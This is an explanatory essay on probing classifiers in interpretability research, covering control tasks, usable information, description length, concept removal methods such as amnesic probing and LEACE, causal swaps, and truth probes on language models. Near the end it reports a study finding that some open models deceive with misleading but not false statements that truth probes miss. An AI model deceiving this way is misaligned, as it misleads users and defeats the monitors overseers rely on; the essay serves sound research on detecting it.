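A successful probe shows that a particular kind of classifier can predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers often want to conclude more, for instance that training taught the network to pick out the property, or that the network relies on it. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when probing flourished. Over the next few years, researchers argued about what the results meant, much as neuroscientists had already argued about brain scans. Much of current practice comes from that argument about probing.

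### Training a probe

Part-of-speech tagging is the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish parts of speech, a researcher would:

1. get a collection of sentences with a tag for every word;
2. run the sentences through the model and save the activation for each word at one layer;
3. fit a classifier that predicts the tag from the activation, without changing the model;
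4. test the classifier on new sentences;
5. compare its accuracy with some baselines.

A common choice of classifier is a linear probe, which turns an activation h into a probability for each tag:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per tag, and each row is a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying a row by h and adding a fixed amount from b gives the score for that tag. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to 1. Scores of 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fitting the probe means adjusting A and b until the correct tags get high probabilities. With only two labels, such as "Texas" and "not Texas", the probe reduces to one direction and a cut-off.

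Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label. Other baselines give the classifier simpler inputs, such as one fixed vector per word, or activations from a network with random weights. Some researchers also use human performance or a model trained specifically for the task as an upper reference point.

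The random baseline can score nearly as high as the trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of its word vectors. A linear probe on the first layer assigned the correct part-of-speech tag, out of 45, 97.2 percent of the time. When they kept the word vectors but replaced the layers above them with an untrained network, the probe still scored 96.3 percent.

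### Did the probe just memorise the words?

Shen and colleagues warn that a probe for parts of speech may only be detecting particular words, in which case it can do well by learning a list of words and their parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb whatever its role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise tags for individual words. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be a preposition throughout. There is no reason to expect a network to represent these random tags, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

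| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe can learn nearly any list of words and tags. It has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. On a second task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on, it did slightly better on a random rule (93.0 percent) than on the real grammar (92.3 percent).

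Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to treating memorisation as a fault, arguing that knowing a language includes having memorised its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 percent on them and ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Control tasks suit properties of single words,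 but Belinkov finds it less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to each case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat the controls by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

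### No layer has more information than the input

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic problem. Let T be a word's tag, S the sentence and R the activations that a network computes from the sentence. The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which says that computing something from data cannot add information about anything else. It follows that:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The activations at any layer contain no more information about parts of speech than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues add that the two amounts are equal if every sentence produces different activations, since one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. They consider this a mild assumption, because it fails only if two sentences produce exactly the same long list of real numbers.

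If they are right, a perfect probe would get the same score at every layer, and we would learn about English from the score, not about the network. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals even though the retina doesn't recognise objects.

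Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information present and a better probe gives a tighter one. They see no difference between a probe that finds the information and a probe that learns the task.

In their own experiment, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For English, uncertainty about a tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given the fastText vector and to 0.23 given BERT's activation. But BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In theory it could never do worse, because its activation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. With limited training data, however, the probes couldn't extract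 all the information. They took this as a reason to define "ease of extraction" properly, but did not attempt it.

### Information a limited decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition of this kind. Its example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. Like the encrypted file that Baker and colleagues describe, the messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but almost no usable information for anyone who lacks the computing power to break the code.

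The definition therefore names the decoder. Let V be the set of predictors that the decoder may use, and let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Usable information is the improvement over having no input at all, written ∅:

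I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information, but with a smaller V it can be much less. In the version of the toy network whose second unit shows whether a and b differ, the activation has 1 bit of Shannon information about b but 0 bits that a linear softmax probe can use. Such a probe can guess b correctly in three of the four cases, but it then gives the wrong answer in the fourth such a high probability that its predictions score no better on average than answering "50 percent" every time.

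Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decoding a message creates usable information, and a neural network layer can do the same, so it makes sense to ask at which layer a property becomes easy to read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to activations that have high total information about a property, but in a form too nonlinear for a simple decoder to read.

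Choosing V is difficult. Many researchers allow only linear probes because a later layer could easily compute a weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues call this a reasonable stand-in in many cases, but point out that most steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the next layer could extract. Whatever V a researcher chooses, the network may still not use information that is available to a later layer.

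### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract a property. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a probe, a tag that the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits. That is 0.04 bits if p is 0.97, and about 5.5 bits if all 45 tags are equally likely. But Bob starts without the probe, so the message needs extra bits to convey it.

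One of their methods, the online code, does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, and she uses hers to send the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until Bob has all the tags. If the batches end at tags t₁, t₂ and so on, and there are K possible tags, the total length is:

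L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1 | activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ tags. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later batches take few bits to send. In the other method, Alice sends the probe's weights too, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. The two methods gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo:

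| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags took about 75 percent more bits to send. Accuracy gave this misleading ranking in eight of the ten probe designs tested, while code length gave it in none.

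Belinkov reports mixed evidence on whether a network is more likely to use a property that is easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that models' predictions were more often consistent with a property when its description length was short. In 2020, Tamkin and colleagues had found a mismatch between the features that probes read well and the features that mattered during further training on the same task.

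### Decodable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network's activations carry properties that its task does not require. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs cannot use tense to tell the answers apart, because tense never varies. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

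One of the four networks added up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word, and each summarised the result differently. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. Its training and test sentences had different target words, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a list.

The probes were about equally accurate whether or not the network could have used the property. Guessing tense would give 50 percent accuracy. For the LSTM that averaged its states, the tense probe scored 82.79 percent after past-tense training and 82.93 percent after ordinary training. Across all four networks and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons the network that could not use the property scored higher.

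Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same LSTM with random word vectors and trained it on the full collection, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.48 to 61.4 percent. But even with random vectors, past-tense training made little difference (63.07 percent, against 63.75 after ordinary training).

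The tense result could be a side effect of keeping track of words. A network has to do this to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and English verbs usually show their tense.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Ravichander and colleagues gave an LSTM pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and trained it to report whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter. The c had nothing to do with the answer, and the network got every test pair right. A probe could still detect the c with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

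They then tried to remove the c by training the network to defeat a second classifier meant to detect it. That classifier did no better than chance, but a fresh probe still detected the c at least 94 percent of the time. So a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, either.

These networks were small, and none was a transformer. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a network need not use the information that can be decoded from it.

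Much larger models also retain information that a question does not call for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours and materials of objects not mentioned in the question, mostly with near-perfect accuracy. This is weaker evidence of useless information than the result from smaller models, because a general-purpose model may need those details for a follow-up question. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role.

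### Who is doing the decoding?

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans in much the same way. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues argue that many of these studies treat the experimenter as the receiver of the brain's signals, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can receive. They give the example of a thermostat. In one design, the heater is on whenever current flows in the wire. In the other, each pulse of current toggles the heater on or off. The same current means different things in the two designs, and an experimenter who measures only the wire cannot tell which design is in use.

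A classifier may also combine signals that no part of the brain combines. Researchers can read the orientation of a striped pattern from activity across the whole of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but a neuron in the next area, V2, receives input from only a small patch of V1. De-Wit and colleagues discuss an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a classifier could tell from activity in any of several brain areas which of three kinds of shape a person was seeing. The classifier's mistakes tended to match the person's own in only one of these areas. That makes this area a better candidate for the source of the person's answers, though a correlation with behaviour does not show that the area's activity causes them.

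In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption that decoding information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, even if information partly determines what a brain state represents, because researchers rarely know what information a classifier has picked up. For example, classifiers read the direction of motion better from V1 than from area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

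Part of this problem is specific to brain scans, where one measurement can cover about 40,000 neurons. Researchers can record every number in an artificial network exactly, but they still don't know which of many correlated properties a probe has picked up, or whether any later layer combines the numbers as the probe does.

In Floridi's definition of environmental information, one thing carries information about another *for an observer*. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) similarly describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". In a probing experiment, the observer is the researcher with a chosen class of probes and a set of labelled examples. The result is therefore a claim about information "as", and it is complete only if it specifies that observer, as in "for a linear probe trained on these sentences, this activation carries the information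 that the word is a noun".

de-Wit and colleagues are stricter than Floridi. On their view, a neuron whose firing never affects anything else in the brain carries no information there, however well it correlates with what the person sees. Floridi's tree rings carry information about a tree's age even though nothing in the tree reads them. The disagreement is partly about the word "information", and either usage works as long as nobody slides from one observer to another.

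Sometimes we care mainly about what an outside observer can learn. de-Wit and colleagues give the example of doctors who use a scan to find out whether a patient in a coma is conscious. Fedzechkina and colleagues consider attackers who might extract private details from a model's outputs. They found that when a model answered a question about a picture, its scores for the most likely next words, which users can often see, also revealed details the question had not asked about. An attacker can exploit those details whether or not the model uses them.

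## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing the part of its activations that carries the property and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can remove the property, so that probes no longer find it, or swap in the value it had when the model ran on a different input. Removal shows whether the model does worse without the property. A swap is a stricter test because the researcher has to predict the new output.

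### Removing a property

A linear probe for a property with two values, such as singular and plural, has a single direction θ. This formula removes the part of an activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Here θ·h measures how far h extends along θ, as before, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of θ's squared entries. In the earlier example, with the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), θ·h was 2.2. Since ‖θ‖² is 1, the new activation is (3, −0.32, 0.24). It no longer extends along the direction, and the probe now gives the same answer for every input.

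A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so removal usually takes several rounds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until probes do no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
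4. Run the rest of the model on the edited activations and measure how its behaviour changes.
5. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions.

They tested BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, whose activations have 768 entries. They removed six properties from the last layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time because it could see the word it was predicting.

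| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
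| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. BERT's last step doesn't seem to use it, though earlier layers may have. The 12-tag result is good evidence of use, because removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4.

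The fall to 7 percent is much weaker evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations than it seems. The procedure removed up to 738 of 768 directions, which leaves little of the activation, whatever those directions carry. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden from BERT, both kinds of removal left exactly 4.67 percent accuracy, which by their own rule is no evidence of use.

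The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the number of mistakes. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing part-of-speech information might well cause such mistakes.

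### A smaller edit

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name that removes a property in one step. It relies on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. To hide singular and plural from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the average singular activation equal the average plural one. The method does this with the formula:

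r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the ways to hide the property from linear classifiers by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, this one changes the activations least on average.

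For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 directions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. The two methods gave different results about where BERT uses parts of speech. The older one did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The result at layer 6 may reflect the size of the edit more than BERT's use of parts of speech.

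Because LEACE makes such small edits, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts tokens only from how common they are. Losing part-of-speech information alone seems unlikely to make a model worse than that baseline, so some of the damage probably came from giving the layers activations unlike any in training.

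### When the property has a close companion

Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. The toy network described earlier, whose activation is (a, b) and whose output copies a, shows how this can mislead. Suppose a and b agree 90 percent of the time, and we want to know whether the network uses b.

The first probe reads b from the second unit, so we set that unit to zero. But the first unit still predicts b with 90 percent accuracy, so the next round sets that unit to zero too. The output is now always 0, and we wrongly conclude that the network uses b. If a and b had been independent, the procedure would have stopped after removing the second unit, and the output would not have changed.

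In a network with only two units, the random control would reveal the mistake, because removing any two directions erases everything. If the two units were among hundreds of others, removing two random directions would do almost nothing, so the control would not reveal it.

In another control, Elazar and colleagues give the removed property back to the model and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, they conclude that losing the property is enough to explain the damage. This control would also support the wrong conclusion in the toy network, where giving back b would raise accuracy from 50 to 90 percent because b is a good substitute for a. Elazar and colleagues do warn against reading too much causation into their results, because probes can rely on any feature that happens to correlate with the labels.

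LEACE does less harm here. It fixes the second unit at 0.5 and turns the first into a − 0.8(b − 0.5). Every output moves by 0.4, but rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 still gives the right answer. A linear probe can then predict b no better than a constant guess would. However, the first unit now takes a different value for each combination of a and b (0.4, −0.4, 1.4 and 0.6), so a later nonlinear layer could recover b exactly.

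Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found the same kind of error in trained classifiers. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions, so they trained it only on examples that all contained such words or all lacked them. This gave the classifier no reason to use negation, so removing negation should have made no difference. But whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used to remove it, enough rounds of removal reduced the classifier to guessing. Amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

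They also proved that this can happen when the property's own features are enough for a perfect probe. If correlated features help separate the two groups more widely, the probe gives them some weight, and even the first round of removal damages them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a later method, SPLINCE, that hides a property from linear classifiers while preserving how the activations correlate with the label for the main task. This should help when a researcher knows what to protect, but in the toy network the researcher would already have to know about a.

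### Singular and plural in BERT

A removal test is easier to interpret when the task requires the property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". Preferring "goes" to "go" requires the information that the subject is singular. They removed number information at one layer at a time, from the activation at either the noun ("boy") or the gap, and measured the fall in accuracy.

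| Layer | Fall after removal at the noun (points) | Fall after removal at the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing random directions lowered the score by at most 1 point in any of these layers. A probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards BERT no longer depended on it there, since the information had already reached the gap.

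At layer 8, removing number from either place lowers BERT's score by 4 points or less, probably because BERT has the information in several places by then and losing one copy doesn't matter much. Lasri and colleagues found support for this when they blocked attention between tokens. Preventing the gap from attending to the noun lowered the score by about 10 points, but preventing every token from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40, so much of the information travels through other words. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might therefore wrongly conclude that BERT hardly uses number. More generally, a removal test with no effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

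They also found that BERT uses different directions for number in nouns and in verbs. Removing the noun directions at the gap had no effect, and neither did removing the verb directions at the noun. Yet a single probe could read number from both. Removing the directions this shared probe used made BERT do worse when they were removed at the noun, but hardly affected it when they were removed at the gap.

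### Swapping

A swap involves two inputs, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the base and the source. The model processes the base, but with some of its activations replaced by those it produces for the source. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced Texas with California and the model answered "Sacramento".

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds x and y first, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher would:

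1. run the network on the source (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at L;
2. run it on the base (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but with the saved activation at L;
3. compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12;
4. repeat this for other pairs of inputs.

If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the sum of all three numbers, the output would be 15, and if the network ignored L, the output would still be 6. A removal test would be less informative, because the output could go wrong whatever L held, as long as the network used it.

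Geiger and colleagues call the hypothesis a causal abstraction of the network if its predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable. They don't expect a perfect match in practice. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A known procedure gives the right answers by comparing matching phrases and then combining the results. Geiger and colleagues tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that BERT got right, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer.

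Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps worked well at only a few, the best of them in layer 4. Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusions to the set of examples within which the swaps worked.

The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. Suppose someone thinks that the first unit of the toy network carries b and determines the output. They swap in that unit's value from a source and predict that the output will be the source's b. The output will actually be the source's a, but because a and b usually agree, the prediction is correct for 90 percent of the swaps. Only sources in which a and b differ can reveal the mistake, so if the test included none, the prediction would be correct every time.

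### Swaps that create a new path

Replacing an entire activation changes many things at once, so researchers often swap only along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Distributed alignment search finds the direction v by training, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that the search can settle on a direction the model doesn't normally use.

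Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the middle unit plus the last unit. The output is therefore x, which comes entirely from the last unit. The first unit is "disconnected", meaning that it has no effect on the output. The middle unit is "dormant", meaning that it could change the output but is always 0.

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the last unit changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping along (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction with no component in the last unit, changes the activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and adds part of it to the middle unit. No input could produce this activation without the swap, because the middle unit is 0 for every input.

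Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads whose output determines which position later heads ignore, and had found no significant contribution from the perceptron in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that perceptron and another in the running total to which every layer adds its results, taken after layer 8. They measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means no preference was left.

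| What the swap replaced | Inside the layer 8 perceptron (%) | Running total after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the running total, all three swaps had similar effects. Inside the perceptron, most of the effect disappeared when the swap left out the part of the direction that the next step ignores. Swapping the whole perceptron activation, which includes the trained direction, slightly strengthened the right answer.

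Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the training method, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such directions a real part of the geometry of a network's activations, which naturally vary in ways that the next step ignores. They also argue that the test would reject directions everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, for example, the last unit is the obvious right answer, but removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

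This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, a swap along it gives exactly 5 and the discrepancy disappears. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs this way, but say that this would make the discrepancy larger. A swap along the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in such a simple network.

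Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The swap inside the perceptron changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so shifting the model's preference almost halfway is a large effect for one component.

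Both sides agree on what happens in the three-unit network, and Makelov and colleagues accept that a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the real one. Whether to call it an illusion is partly a matter of taste, but Makelov and colleagues have the better case about how to decide what a model uses, because a swap through a dormant path shows what the network could do with a signal it doesn't normally receive.

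Tests based on gradients leave the activations alone but face a related problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's sensitivity to small changes lies along a probe's directions, in order to study when models learn a concept during training. As a test of use, this measure would fail in the three-unit network. The natural probe for x weights the first and last units equally, and only 10 percent of the output's sensitivity lies along that direction, compared with 33 percent on average for a random direction. Most of the sensitivity is to the middle unit, which is always 0.

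### How much freedom does the researcher have?

Training can find a direction that changes a model's behaviour even in a component that has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones and still found a direction inside it that changed GPT-2's behaviour, with a stronger effect than with the real weights. They had tested their directions on new names and sentence patterns, so memorised examples alone don't explain the result.

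More flexible mappings make the problem worse. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lets researchers first translate the activations into new variables, provided that the translation can be reversed, and then swap those. As Pimentel and colleagues argued about probes, an activation usually determines the input. If there were no other limit, a sufficiently complicated translation could therefore recover the input, run the hypothesized algorithm, and choose an activation that leads to the predicted output. The swaps would succeed even though the translation, rather than the network, ran the algorithm.

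Swap experiments therefore need a limit on which translations they allow, just as a claim about what information a probe can use has to name the class of decoders. A result for a single direction is more informative than the same result for an arbitrary nonlinear translation. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the success comes from the search itself.

### What a clean result supports

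Suppose that all the swaps give the predicted outputs, the mapping is simple, a random network fails the same test, and the inputs separate the property from others that usually occur with it. Wu and colleagues say that the hypothesis is then a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. This supports the causal claim that, for the tested behaviour and similar inputs, this part of the activation affects the output as hypothesised. The network may also compute the output by other routes, or use the same activation differently in another task.

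Geiger and colleagues say that successful swaps also reveal what information the activation encodes. For the adding network, this would be the sum x + y. The swaps rule out x alone and the sum of all three numbers. But as with the toy network's first unit, they don't rule out reading the activation as an instruction, in this case to add a particular amount to z.

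## Where have probing results run content and use together?

When researchers confuse what a probe can find with what a model uses, the confusion usually comes from a label such as "truth", a verb such as "knows", or a title that overstates the results. Few now argue outright that a model must use a property because a probe can find it. Several recent papers aim to show the difference between finding a property and showing that the model uses it, but some of them overstate their own findings in a different way.

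### A truth probe that fails on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on the activations of OPT 6.7b, a Facebook language model, to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so that a good score would suggest a general representation of truth.

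Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, the probes classified 83 percent of statements about science correctly without having trained on that topic. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 percent at the last layer and 37 percent at two slightly earlier ones. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

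A probe that tracked truth would have scored about 83 percent again, while one that ignored the word "not" would have been right only where it was wrong before, about 17 percent of the time. These probes did neither, and adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised their accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found some other feature, which correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. In Floridi's terms, the evidence supports a claim of information "as", because the activations correlate with something a probe can read. The mistake was to call that feature truth, and an intervention might not have caught the error, since a model could easily use the feature. The result shows only that these probes didn't find a representation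 of truth in LLaMA, which may still have one.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that correctly classified such a statement as not false would not detect the deception.

### What pushes Gemma towards "True"?

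Later truth probes work better on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues published one in 2024 that separates whether a statement is true from whether it is phrased affirmatively or as a negation. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after instructing the model to judge statements incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5.

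The layer has 16,384 sparse autoencoder features. Of the 100 most closely aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The difference between the first two groups was smaller on held-out statements, where removing the first flipped 12.2 percent of answers and removing the second flipped 8.5 percent.

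Some of the results support the probe more than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The ranking by alignment also does not account for how active a feature is, so it can rank a feature highly even if that feature rarely fires and contributes little to the probe's reading. When the researchers instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's readings, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 best-aligned features. Of all the sets of 16 they compared, this one had the largest effect on both the probe's reading and the model's answers.

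It is less clear what these features represent. Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements and "False" to the other 90. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of the "True" answers (12 percent) to "False" but only 4 of the "False" answers (4 percent) to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True", which fits their being an instruction to answer "True" at least as well as their being a description of the statement as true.

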